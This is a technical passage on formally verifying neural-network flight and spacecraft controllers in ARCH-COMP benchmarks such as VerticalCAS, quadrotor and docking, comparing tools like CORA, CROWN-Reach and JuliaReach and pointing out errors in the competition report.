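In the competition, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, with τ = 25 and "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. The ownship descends towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. At the end of each of the next ten seconds, the two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically, whatever the pilot chooses.

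The pilot can choose among three accelerations each second, so there can be up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of responses to check. The competition therefore lets tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. These two pilot behaviours and four descent speeds make eight cases. The times are in seconds.

| Descent speed (ft/s) | Pilot | Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
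|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | middle | verified | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 |
| 22.5 | middle | verified | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 |
| 25.5 | middle | falsified | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| 28.5 | middle | falsified | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| 19.5 | worst | verified | 0.118 | 0.269 | not attempted |
| 22.5 | worst | falsified | 0.061 | 0.204 | not attempted |
| 25.5 | worst | falsified | 0.042 | 0.030 | not attempted |
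| 28.5 | worst | falsified | 0.032 | 0.040 | not attempted |

The tools agree on every case that more than one of them covered. immrax did not take part. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for discrete time with several networks, so their teams wrote special programs for this problem. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that the network gives the same advisory for the whole computed set. If the network gave two advisories, the tool would have to follow both.

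Verifying even the "worst" case doesn't quite establish the stated requirement, because picking the most dangerous acceleration each second doesn't necessarily produce the most dangerous ten seconds. A faster climb now can change the network's next advisory. Other methods model the pilot's choices directly. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) translated systems with such choices into optimisation problems with some whole-number unknowns and tested the approach on a variant of VerticalCAS.

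### Are the five failures the network's fault?

A short calculation, which Sasaki and colleagues do not give, answers this for four of the five. It uses only the benchmark's own update equations. Let s be the ownship's descent speed at the start, and let a₁ and a₂ be its upward accelerations in the first and second seconds. After two steps, the intruder's relative altitude is

h(2) = h(0) + 2s − 1.5a₁ − 0.5a₂.

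No advisory permits an upward acceleration above g/3, which is 10.73 ft/s². The best that any network could achieve is therefore h(0) + 2s − 21.47. Starting from h(0) = −129, an ownship that pulls up at g/3 from the first moment gets these separations, in feet:

| Descent speed (ft/s) | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | −114.9 | −111.5 | −118.8 |
| 22.5 | −111.9 | −105.5 | −109.8 |
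| 25.5 | −108.9 | **−99.5** | −100.8 |
| 28.5 | −105.9 | **−93.5** | **−91.8** |

At 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s the ownship is inside the forbidden 100 feet after two seconds, whatever the advisory. It can't avoid this by diving past the intruder, because at 25.5 ft/s even the strongest permitted descent leaves it 98 feet above the intruder after one second. The tools' results on these four cases are correct, but would be the same for any other set of networks.

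At 25.5 ft/s, an ownship starting at the upper edge of the range breaks the limit by about six inches, while one starting at −133 feet would clear it by more than three feet. Only starts within about half a foot of the upper edge are bound to break the limit, but the requirement covers the whole range, so it is violated. At 28.5 ft/s, every start in the range fails.

A better network could have avoided the fifth failure, at 22.5 ft/s with the worst pilot. This pilot responds to an ordinary climb advisory with only g/4, so the separation is 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 feet after three, which breaks the limit. If the system instead strengthened the climb advisory after one second, the pilot would have to use g/3 from then on, and the ownship would never come closer than 101.4 feet. With the middle pilot, an ordinary climb advisory is enough, and the closest approach is 102.8 feet.

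Calling even this a safety fault would be harsh, because the benchmark's requirement is much stricter than avoiding a near collision. It requires 100 feet of vertical separation from the first second, when the aircraft still have 24 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. They have 15 seconds left after the tenth. (These figures assume that τ, the time until horizontal separation is lost, counts down, as in the report's text and the original paper. The report's update equation instead adds one to τ each second.) Julian and Kochenderfer's training penalised near collisions only at τ = 0, but it penalised strengthening an advisory at any time. Letting the ownship dip to 98 feet above an intruder that is still some 20 seconds away is consistent with that training.

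Suppose the pilot in one of the hopeless cases is descending at 25.5 ft/s and responds to a climb advisory by accelerating upward at g/4, the gentlest rate permitted, until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. At τ = 0, the ownship is nearly 600 feet above the intruder.

The competition report gives the wrong unit for the 1,500 in that sentence. It lists advisories such as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer use feet per minute, so the two thresholds are 25 and about 42 feet per second. The starting descent speeds, however, must be in feet per second, because the update equations add them directly to an altitude in feet every second.

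Mixing feet per second with feet per minute could make a program wrong without anyone noticing. If it compared a climb rate in feet per second with 1,500, the pilot would keep accelerating and never comply, because ten seconds at g/3 add only 107 ft/s. *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, JuliaReach's page on the benchmark, gives the advisories in feet per minute and stores the thresholds as the plain numbers 1500 and 2500, so its result depends on the unit of the climb rate. Mixing the units probably doesn't affect the verdicts. All five failures happen within three seconds, before the ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min), and in the verified cases it moves away from the intruder with or without a threshold. A climb rate in the wrong unit would matter more if it also went into the network.

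### Airplane

The Airplane benchmark has the largest plant of the three. Twelve variables give the airplane's position, its velocity along its own three axes, its roll, pitch and yaw angles, and its three rotation rates. Every 0.1 seconds, the network reads all twelve and commands three forces and three turning moments.

The equations of motion are the standard ones for a rigid body, with placeholder values of 1 for the mass, the three moments of inertia and gravity. The benchmark has no aerodynamic model because it assumes that the forces the network commands already include lift and drag. Amir Maleki and Chelsea Sidrane's examples include training code, and the controller learned by behaviour cloning, which is imitating another controller's recorded decisions.

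The position and the rotation rates start at zero, and the three velocities and three angles can each start anywhere from 0 to 1. For two seconds, the sideways position and all three angles must stay between −1 and 1.

CORA falsified this in 6.8 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 6.1 and JuliaReach in 1.9. JuliaReach's run from the highest starting values exceeded the sideways bound within 0.7 seconds.

The starting set includes angles up to 1 radian (57 degrees), the largest the requirement allows. When a run starts at that angle, the network's first command must turn the airplane back, because even a tiny turn the other way violates the requirement. The sideways limit is less strict at first because every run starts in the middle of the allowed range, but the airplane can be moving quickly.

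Unlike most of the VerticalCAS failures, this one appears from the equations to be due to the network. From JuliaReach's starting state, the airplane initially moves sideways at about 1.27 units per second. Gravity acts only vertically, so only the network's forces can change that speed. If those forces had cancelled out, the airplane would have drifted only 0.89 units in 0.7 seconds and stayed in bounds. The network must therefore have pushed it outwards on balance.

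A controller that pushed in the right direction could have kept the airplane within the sideways limit. Stopping within one unit from the fastest possible sideways start, about 1.73 units per second, takes a steady deceleration of 1.5, which requires a force of one and a half times the airplane's weight. The benchmark specifies no limit on the forces. The angles could also have stayed in bounds if the controller had applied a moment quickly enough in the right direction. The fault could lie in the network's imitation or in the controller it imitated, since the benchmark's description does not specify whether the original controller met this requirement.

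A falsified verdict also doesn't show how much of the starting set leads to a violation. The violating run starts at the extreme corner, so gentle starts near zero could still be safe, but the 2026 results do not include a proof for any smaller set.

### Attitude Control

The third problem is to control the orientation of a rigid body, such as a satellite. The body's state consists of three rotation rates, ω₁ to ω₃, and three *Rodrigues parameters*, which describe its orientation as a single rotation from a reference position. The parameters form a vector that points along the rotation axis and whose length is the tangent of half the rotation angle. The network has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each and outputs three torques every 0.1 seconds.

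The starting set is very small. Each of the six variables has a range only 0.01 wide, a hundredth of the width of the Airplane's ranges. The body starts about 105 degrees away from its reference position and rotating. The requirement is to avoid a box of states for three seconds:

| Variable | At the start | In the unsafe box |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | −0.45 to −0.44 | −0.2 to 0 |
| ω₂ | −0.55 to −0.54 | −0.5 to −0.4 |
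| ω₃ | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0 to 0.2 |
| First parameter | −0.75 to −0.74 | −0.7 to −0.6 |
| Second parameter | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Third parameter | −0.65 to −0.64 | −0.4 to −0.2 |

In every row, the unsafe range is closer to zero than the starting values, so a controller that brings the body to rest moves it toward the unsafe box. However, a state is unsafe only if all six variables are in their unsafe ranges at once. A tool succeeds if it shows that, at every moment, at least one of the six is outside its unsafe range.

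CROWN-Reach proved the requirement in 3.2 seconds, CORA in 5.2 and JuliaReach in 7.2.

It is unclear whether immrax verified or falsified the Attitude Control problem. The results table marks it as falsified after 0.9 seconds, but the accompanying text says that the team verified it. The report's closing discussion names Attitude Control as a problem on which immrax's continuous feedback leads to a different outcome, which fits the table. However, the team describes the failing run for the single pendulum but no run that enters the unsafe box for Attitude Control, which fits the text. The benchmark's definition may have added to the confusion, because it ends by saying that the aim is to show that the specification "does not hold", which contradicts the three proofs.

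There is also an apparent mistake in the plant. The rotation-rate equations are correct for a body with moments of inertia 4, 2 and 1. The orientation equations are not the standard ones for Rodrigues parameters. If r is the arrow of parameters, the standard equation is

r′ = ½(ω + r × ω + r(r · ω)).

Sasaki and colleagues print the last term as |r|²(ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃), added equally to all three components. This cannot describe a real body. If a body has turned only about its first axis and is still spinning only about that axis, its second and third parameters should stay at zero, but the printed equations make both change.

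The difference is large in the region that the benchmark uses. At the start, the first parameter should grow at about 0.08 per second, but under the printed equation it falls at about 0.43 per second. If the tools used the printed equations, their proofs are valid for those equations, which don't describe a real rotating body. The network learned from a controller designed for a real rotating body, so its good behaviour in the benchmark may be partly luck.

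### Proofs for whole encounters

Researchers working separately on neural collision avoidance have sought much broader guarantees than one covering ten seconds from a four-foot range of altitudes. ACAS X chooses its advisories from score tables that are too large for the memory of current aircraft computers, and a neural network can replace a table at a small fraction of the size. An authority that certifies the aircraft would want to know that the network is still safe in every encounter.

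Julian and Kochenderfer's original paper contained a first proof, and they refined it the same year in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The method has four steps:

1. Cut the space of encounters into cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft are at similar altitudes.
2. For each cell, use a network verification tool to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere inside it.
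3. Assume that any of those advisories can come from any point in the cell. Move the cell forward one second with every acceleration the pilot might use, and mark all the cells that the result touches.
4. Repeat while τ counts down. If no marked cell is a near collision at τ = 0, the system is safe at that moment.

The first version needed 175 hours of processor time to run 32.8 million queries about the networks. The second used a faster verification tool and ran 52.5 million queries in 5.5 hours. It also continued past τ = 0, because an intruder flying alongside at the same speed could stay close indefinitely. At 29 seconds past τ = 0, the set of marked cells stopped changing and would stay the same every second after that, so the proof has no time limit.

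The proof depends on how closely the pilot follows the advisories. In the second paper, a climb advisory produces an acceleration within δ of 12.2 ft/s², and the other advisories have the same tolerance. If δ is zero, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically at τ = 0. The guaranteed separation is 215 feet at δ = 2, 101 feet at δ = 5 and 12 feet at δ = 6, where the proof fails. That failure doesn't show that a collision is possible, because the marked cells are an over-approximation.

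All the pilot accelerations in the competition's benchmark lie within the δ = 5 limits, but the proof does not contradict the five "falsified" verdicts. The proof concerns near collisions at τ = 0 and afterwards, whereas the competition's limit applies while τ is between 24 and 15. The proof also starts each encounter at τ = 40 or at the edge of the altitude range, so it may never reach the competition's starting states. The second paper's networks are also slightly larger, with 25 neurons in each layer.

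The guarantee fails if the pilot can take up to three seconds to react, and so may follow any advisory issued in that time. The system can then reverse its advice each time the pilot acts on an old advisory, until the aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the network that forbids a second reversal, and with this rule they proved the guarantee for that delay.

Turning advisories were harder to prove safe. The proof for HorizontalCAS, the companion system that issues them, took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours, and it failed when the aircraft's turn rates could vary even slightly. The researchers lowered the penalty for alerting and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof then held with a variation of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also requires the intruder to be slower than the ownship, because a faster intruder could chase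 the ownship.

### How likely, instead of whether

A reachability proof treats every possible event alike. If a near collision takes an absurdly unlikely series of pilot responses, the method still reports it as reachable. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore computed an upper bound on the probability of a near collision from each cell. For a cell c, it is

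P(c) = max over advisories a in c of Σ pᵢ · Pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the pilot's i-th possible response to a, and Pᵢ is the largest bound among the cells to which that response could lead. Cells that overlap a near collision have P = 1, and the calculation works backwards from them.

Suppose a pilot responds to an advisory gently with probability 0.25, normally with probability 0.5 and strongly with probability 0.25, and the worst cells these responses lead to have bounds of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The bound for that advisory is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If the network could also give a different advisory somewhere in the cell, with a bound of 0.3, the bound for the whole cell is the larger value, 0.3.

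The method splits a cell only if the network can give more than one advisory inside it, which keeps the bounds from growing too large. Katz and colleagues report that the resulting guarantees for collision-avoidance networks are meaningful. But the guarantees depend on the assumed probabilities, so someone has to measure how real pilots respond before the bounds can be applied to real flights.

### Checking every state against proven rules

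Teuber and colleagues took the third route, checking a network against rules that earlier researchers had proved safe with differential dynamic logic. They examined a different set of VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, for an intruder in level flight. Their check covered relative altitudes within 8,000 feet, climb and descent rates up to 100 ft/s, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. They left out "clear of conflict" advisories, as the earlier work had.

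Two of the eight remaining networks passed, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. If an encounter starts in a state that the rules cover, the advisories of these two networks never lead to a near collision. The other six networks failed. For each of them, the tool listed every region of states in which the network breaks the rules, which took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. The number of regions ranged from 5,259 to 49,428. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb, then calls for a stronger descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend as well, they found violations even for the two networks that had passed.

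The two studies tested different networks and asked different questions, so this result does not contradict the 2019 proofs. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the beginning, so a bad advisory does not affect their proof if the system keeps the aircraft out of the state that triggers it. Teuber and colleagues checked every state from which the rules can still guarantee safety, however the aircraft got there. Their test is harder to pass, and it is more useful if another aircraft might appear suddenly at close range.

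*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that the networks for turning advisories can also lead to collisions. It rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, and searches backwards from collisions to find encounters that lead to them. Teuber and colleagues object that methods which round the state analyse a substitute for the real system. This objection is stronger against a proof of safety than against a collision, because anyone can check a collision by replaying the encounter with the original network.

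### Keeping the table for the network's mistakes

One response to these failures is to stop relying on the network alone. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare a trained network with the original table at every grid point and store the points where the two disagree. In flight, the system checks this list first and runs the network only if the current state is not there. On the grid, the combination matches the table exactly, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a longer list.

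In the best configurations, the network alone reproduces at least 97% of the table. For turning advisories, the whole package is almost a thousand times smaller than the table, and for climb and descent advisories it is more than ten times smaller. The full ACAS X tables are up to four orders of magnitude larger, so the savings might differ there.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points, while a real encounter almost always falls between them. An earlier version of the method, by other researchers, checked whole boxes of states, including those between grid points, but only for τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove safety, because the table itself may be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues note that the dynamic-logic work that produced their rules had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

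## Why are the quadrotor and spacecraft docking problems so hard to prove?

In the quadrotor problem, a tool has to follow six uncertain quantities through 50 rounds of feedback and finish with a set narrow enough to fit inside a thin band of altitudes. CORA now does this in about half a minute, while JuliaReach succeeds only for a tiny part of the initial set. The docking problem has just four variables and a linear plant, but no tool proved it in 2026. Its fastest starting states lie within 2% of a speed limit, so a small error in the computed set is enough to make the proof fail.

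### What the quadrotor has to do

Twelve variables describe the drone.

| Group | Variables | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance north, distance east, altitude | Each from −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Velocity | Forwards, sideways and vertical, along the drone's own axes | Each from −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Orientation | Roll, pitch and yaw angles | Zero |
| Rotation | Roll, pitch and yaw rates | Zero |

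Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each sets the thrust and the turning moments for roll and pitch. A thrust command of zero produces just enough thrust to support the drone's weight. The drone has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. The check covers five seconds. The benchmark gives no units, but its value for gravity, 9.81, suggests metres and seconds.

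The quadrotor model has twelve variables, but only eight of them affect the altitude through the physics. The north and east positions and the yaw angle do not appear in the equations that determine the altitude. The yaw rate starts at zero and stays there, because the drone has the same moment of inertia in roll and pitch and nothing commands a yaw moment. These four variables matter to the proof only if they change the network's commands.

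The altitude band is hard to meet, though. The initial set is 0.8 metres wide in altitude and the band is 0.12 metres wide, so the computed set has to shrink almost sevenfold in five seconds. If a tool bounds the thrust command to within 0.01 newtons, less than a thousandth of the drone's weight, but does not capture how the network would later correct such an error, the error could move a 1.4 kg drone about 0.09 metres in that time. The band extends only 0.06 metres either side of its middle, so the tool would have to return "unknown".

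### Three tools on the same drone

In 2026, CORA verified the whole initial set in 33 seconds, according to Sasaki and colleagues. CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces and verified it in 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could not verify it, and immrax had no reported result.

CROWN-Reach ran its pieces in parallel. If all 64 cores of the competition's server were busy throughout, each piece took up to 3.6 minutes of processor time. The team cut the ranges for north, east and altitude into eight parts each and the forward velocity into two, and left the other two velocities whole. Cutting north and east multiplies the number of pieces by 64. Since neither quantity affects the altitude through the physics, these cuts can help only by narrowing the range of readings that the network receives. If a network for this task did not read its horizontal position, the same scheme would need 16 pieces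 instead of 1,024. This is only a rough guide to how much computation the extra inputs add, because the team may not have looked for the smallest possible number of cuts.

JuliaReach's team proved the requirement for initial states within 0.004 of zero in each of the six uncertain variables. This box is 100 times narrower than the full initial set in each direction, so it has (1/100)⁶, or one trillionth, of the volume. One of CROWN-Reach's pieces has about a billion times the volume of this box.

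Covering the full initial set with boxes of JuliaReach's size would take a trillion runs. At 9.5 seconds per run, that is about 300,000 years on one core, or about 4,700 years on the 64-core server. This estimate assumes that every box is as easy to prove as the central one. It may be too high, because the JuliaReach team proved the same box in 2022 and may not have searched for a larger one since.

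The small box also makes the proof easier because JuliaReach's computed set starts 0.008 wide in altitude, so it can grow up to 15-fold and still fit inside the band. The proof may therefore not need to capture how the controller draws different flights together, which a proof for the full initial set must do. This fits JuliaReach's tendency to lose part of the link between the state and the network's command.

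### When the quadrotor was first proved

CORA first proved the quadrotor problem in 2022 or 2023, and the reports contain evidence for both years. According to the 2022 report, CORA reached a verdict on all problems but one without splitting (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2022). The exception was probably docking, which CORA has not solved in any later year. If so, CORA first proved the quadrotor problem in 2022.

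The next report, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the quadrotor proof dates from 2023. It states that two of the three tools solved more instances than the year before. One was NNV, and the other should be CORA, because JuliaReach's verdicts had not changed. The report also credits the quadrotor proof to polynomial zonotopes combined with a newer method that automatically refines the approximation of neurons. Straight-line approximations of all the neurons had not been precise enough. However, the earlier CORA method could already use parabolas, so the report does not rule out a proof in 2022.

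The times since then are clearer.

| Edition | CORA | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 358 s | did not take part |
| 2024 | 215 s | 3,465 s |
| 2025 | 30 s | 3,485 s |
| 2026 | 33 s | 3,466 s |

CORA became almost eleven times faster between 2023 and 2026. Faster hardware does not explain this, because the server had the same processor in 2023 and 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report no hardware change for 2026. Most of the gain was a sevenfold speed-up in 2025. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that CORA's developers tuned its settings on every problem that year to balance precision against computing time. The speed-up may therefore have come more from expert tuning than from a new algorithm.

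NNV did not prove the quadrotor benchmark in 2022, 2023 or 2025. In 2025, two in five tools solved it.

### The docking problem

In the docking problem, an active spacecraft, the *deputy*, approaches a passive one, the *chief*. The state is the deputy's position relative to the chief, sx and sy in metres, and its velocity in the same two directions. The coordinates turn with the chief as it orbits, so sx is always measured away from the planet and sy along the orbit.

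The equations, named after Clohessy and Wiltshire, are a first-order approximation that works when the two craft are close together:

sx″ = 3n²·sx + 2n·sy′ + ux/m

sy″ = −2n·sx′ + uy/m.

Here m is the deputy's mass, 12 kg, and ux and uy are the thrusts. The constant n is the chief's orbital rate, 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. The term 3n²·sx pushes the deputy outward when it is further from the planet than the chief. The terms with 2n come from the rotating coordinates and bend the deputy's path without changing its speed.

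All these effects are weak. At 100 metres, the outward push accelerates the deputy by about 0.0003 m/s². Every term is also linear, which matters more for verification because a tool can then move a set of states forward through this plant with very little error.

The developers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, so it had no existing controller to imitate. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons with tanh, an S-shaped activation function like the sigmoid. It reads the position and velocity once a second and sets the two thrusts. The developers changed the original training procedure by giving the network only the position and velocity as inputs and by limiting its commands with a smooth tanh curve instead of cutting them off at a maximum.

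### A speed limit that tightens

For 40 seconds, the deputy must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the chief:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance.

The limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.2 m/s at the chief itself. With its thrusters off, a deputy can circle the chief on a closed ellipse, sx = A cos(nt) and sy = −2A sin(nt), which satisfies the equations of motion. Its speed on this path never exceeds 2n times its distance from the chief. The limit is 0.2 m/s more than that product, so it allows a deputy to coast on any such ellipse with at least 0.2 m/s to spare.

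The 40 seconds cover only a small part of an approach. A deputy that starts 99 metres away and always flies exactly at the limit needs about 5.7 minutes to reach the chief. It travels about 15 metres in the first 40 seconds.

The initial set is a box in which sx and sy each range from 70 to 106 metres, and each velocity from −0.28 to 0.28 m/s. The fastest initial states have both velocities at an extreme, for a speed of 0.28 × √2, or 0.396 m/s. How close this speed is to the limit depends on the position.

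| Starting position | Distance | Speed limit | Fastest start | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest corner, (70, 70) | 99.0 m | 0.403 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 0.007 m/s |
| Centre, (88, 88) | 124.5 m | 0.456 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 0.060 m/s |
| Farthest corner, (106, 106) | 149.9 m | 0.508 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 0.112 m/s |

At the nearest corner, a deputy heading straight for the chief is 0.0074 m/s below the speed limit. Each second it gets 0.396 metres closer, which lowers the limit by 0.0008 m/s. Without braking, it would break the limit after about nine seconds at constant speed, or about eleven if we include the outward push, which slows it slightly.

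A braking force of 0.008 newtons, less than the weight of a one-gram object on Earth, is enough to keep the margin below the speed limit from shrinking. The controller seems to manage this, since neither CORA's nor JuliaReach's developers report a simulated run that breaks the limit. Proving it for the whole box is harder. If the computed range of commands at the nearest corner still included a push of 0.1 newtons towards the chief, then after one second the computed set would contain a craft over the limit. The tool would have to return "unknown", even if the network never gives that command to a craft moving that fast.

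### No proof, and how close the tools came

Only two of the four tools reported a docking result in 2026, and both results were "unknown". CORA's developers write that their simulations looked stable but that the computed set "explodes over time". They plot the computed positions on a scale from −50 to 200 metres, although a deputy moving at 0.4 m/s can travel only 16 metres in 40 seconds. CORA has failed on this problem every year since 2023, each time after computing for between 74 and 100 seconds.

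The JuliaReach team has proved the requirement for part of the initial set. In 2022 and 2023, its proof covered positions from 87 to 89 metres and velocities within 0.01 m/s of zero, about 1/254,000 of the set by volume. In 2025 and 2026, its proof covered all the positions and half the range of each velocity, a quarter of the set.

The reason for this jump is unclear. JuliaReach's developers loosened the numerical tolerance for the plant from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.5, so the improvement probably did not come from calculating the spacecraft's motion more precisely.

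The quarter that JuliaReach proves is the easy one. The fastest starting speed there is 0.14 × √2, or 0.198 m/s, which is below the limit at any distance from the chief. At the nearest corner, the margin is 0.205 m/s, 28 times the margin in the full problem. A deputy with its thrusters off would also pass, because in 40 seconds orbital effects could raise its speed only to about 0.21 m/s, while the limit would stay above 0.38 m/s. The proof therefore shows that the network never nearly doubles the speed of a slow craft. It does not show whether the network brakes a fast one in time.

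The statistical tool GoTube ran into a related difficulty in 2024. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that its team could state the docking problem only for an initial set with half the original radius. A likely reason is that GoTube starts from a ball of states instead of a box. In four dimensions, a ball stretched in proportion to the box's sides and large enough to contain the whole box reaches twice as far as the box along each axis. It would include spacecraft moving at 0.56 m/s, which break the speed limit at the start.

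### Is the nonlinear requirement to blame?

Sasaki and colleagues describe the plant and the controller as being on the "simpler" side. They say the problem remains unsolved because the requirement sets a nonlinear limit, the only one in the competition.

The speed limit in the docking problem probably makes it harder to prove. Tools usually describe safe or unsafe states with linear inequalities, which define regions with flat sides. The docking limit compares two square roots, and the region it defines is not convex. A deputy moving at 0.4 m/s is safe 100 metres to either side of the chief, but not halfway between those two points, at the chief itself.

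However, JuliaReach proved a quarter of the set with the same nonlinear limit, so the form of the requirement alone cannot explain why it failed on the rest.

A tool could also avoid the nonlinear limit altogether by proving something slightly stronger. The distance to the chief is always at least (sx + sy)/√2, which is linear, so a limit based on this smaller number is stricter than the original. The tool can then replace the circle of allowed velocities with a 32-sided polygon inside it, with its corners pointing in the directions of the fastest starts. The result is 32 linear inequalities, one for each side:

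sx′ cos θ + sy′ sin θ ≤ 0.995 × (0.2 + 2n(sx + sy)/√2),

where θ takes 32 evenly spaced values. Any state that satisfies all 32 obeys the original limit. The polygon gives up at most 0.5% of the allowed speed, or about 0.002 m/s, and nothing at all in the directions of the fastest starts. The margin at the nearest corner stays at 0.0074 m/s. With this substitution, a tool that handles only linear requirements could attempt the problem, though it would face the same thin margin.

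CORA's failure has a different cause. The tool checks the requirement only after computing the set, and a set that has grown to many times its proper size would fail a linear limit too. The plant is linear, so it cannot cause much of this growth. Most of it probably comes from approximating the network's 512 tanh neurons 40 times in a row over a range of positions 36 metres wide, and from the dependencies that CORA discards when it simplifies its sets.

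The evidence so far suggests that the thin margin and the growth of the computed sets are bigger obstacles than the nonlinear limit. It doesn't show which of those two matters more, because halving the velocity range both widens the margin and shrinks the sets. A cleaner experiment would keep the full initial set and raise the constant in the limit from 0.2 to, say, 0.3. If JuliaReach then succeeded, the thin margin would be the main obstacle, and if it still failed, the computed sets would be too large for any reasonable limit. The competition's reports describe no such test.

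The nonlinear limit may still explain why CROWN-Reach and immrax have no docking result, if their input formats accept only linear requirements. Practical problems have also played a part. The docking network has extra layers that rescale its inputs and outputs, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted in 2023 that not every program could read them.

Splitting looks feasible here because only four quantities vary. Dividing each range into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces. If each piece took the 95 seconds that CORA spent on the whole set, all of them would take about four hours on 64 cores. Most pieces would lie far from the limit, and the tool could split the few difficult ones again. It is unclear whether any team has tried this.

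### Training a controller that is easier to verify

A developer can also make the network easier to verify, as the two networks in the competition's navigation problem show. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network after trying individual states. Set-based training, which produced the robust network, makes each adjustment by considering everything the network might do across a set of states.

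In 2026, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. All four tools verified the robust network, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the ordinary one. In 2024, CORA could not verify the ordinary network, although none of its simulations broke the requirement. It succeeded in 2025 with repeated splitting.

Training a network on sets of states instead of single points makes it easier to verify. Suppose a network should command −1 when a drone is 1 metre above its target and −1.1 when it is 1.1 metres above. A network trained only on these two points may match both exactly and still swing between −3 and 2 for heights in between. Simulated flights might rarely reveal this, but a verification tool has to allow for every command in that range. Training on the whole interval from 1 to 1.1 can penalise the width of the range of commands, so the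 network learns to change its command gradually. The tool can then approximate the network more closely, which reduces the error at every control step.

This result may not generalize, because both networks come from one problem with a four-variable robot. The category's double-pendulum problem also has two controllers, labelled "more robust" and "less robust". Three tools found that the more robust controller violates its requirement, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust one meets its own. The two requirements differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the controllers, but it does show that a robust network can still violate its requirement.

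Training can also use the verification tool itself. The tool immrax can calculate how the computed set would change if the network's weights changed slightly. A training program can use this to adjust the weights until the computed set, not only the simulated flights, meets the requirement. Sasaki and colleagues mention this capability but describe no flight controller trained with it, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a quadrotor or docking controller this way in 2025 or 2026. None of the category's flight problems pairs an ordinary network with a robust one.

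In the docking problem, training can't change the starting margin of 0.0074 m/s, which is fixed by the initial set and the speed limit. But a network that learned to brake firmly near the limit would widen the margin quickly. From the corner of the initial set nearest the limit, a steady braking force of 0.1 newtons would double it within the first second.

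## What happens when a learned controller or a safety filter flies the F-16?

In simulation, learned controllers do well on parts of the F-16 problem, but the evidence comes from test runs, not proof. On a real F-16 flown by a human pilot, a safety filter kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits, though the g-load slightly exceeded its limit. Those flights did not show how the filter would handle a learned controller.

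### A learned throttle with a statistical shield

The smallest experiment replaces only the throttle controller in the benchmark's two-variable engine problem. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that improves a controller in small steps. The network reads the air speed and engine power and sets the throttle ten times a second for 60 seconds. The rest of the aircraft stays fixed in level flight.

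The reward penalises speed errors and abrupt throttle changes, and adds a bonus while the speed is within 5% of the target. The requirement, written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about time), is that the speed must stay within 5% of the 500 ft/s target throughout the last ten seconds. The robustness value is 0.05 minus the largest relative speed error in those seconds.

Beirami and Islam compared the network controller on its own, with a rate limiter, and with a conformal shield. They call the rate limiter a rule-based temporal-logic shield, but it only restricts how fast the throttle can move and does not check the requirement.

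The conformal shield uses conformal prediction, which bounds a predictor's next error using its past errors. The bound comes from the same ranking argument as the statistical reachable sets for the F-16. If an engineer has recorded a predictor's error on 99 flights, the error on the next flight from the same source has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest recorded error, whatever the errors' distribution.

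The shield predicts the next speed with a linear formula in the current speed, engine power and throttle. Beirami and Islam measured the formula's errors on runs of the network in normal conditions and set a bound that at most 30% of them exceed. During a run, the shield considers throttle settings close to the previous one, predicts six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, and calculates the worst robustness value that the error bound allows. It then looks for a setting that keeps this value positive.

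The team tested all three versions in four scenarios, without retraining the network. Each percentage comes from 20 runs.

| Scenario | What changes | Allowed error | Network alone | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Nothing | 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
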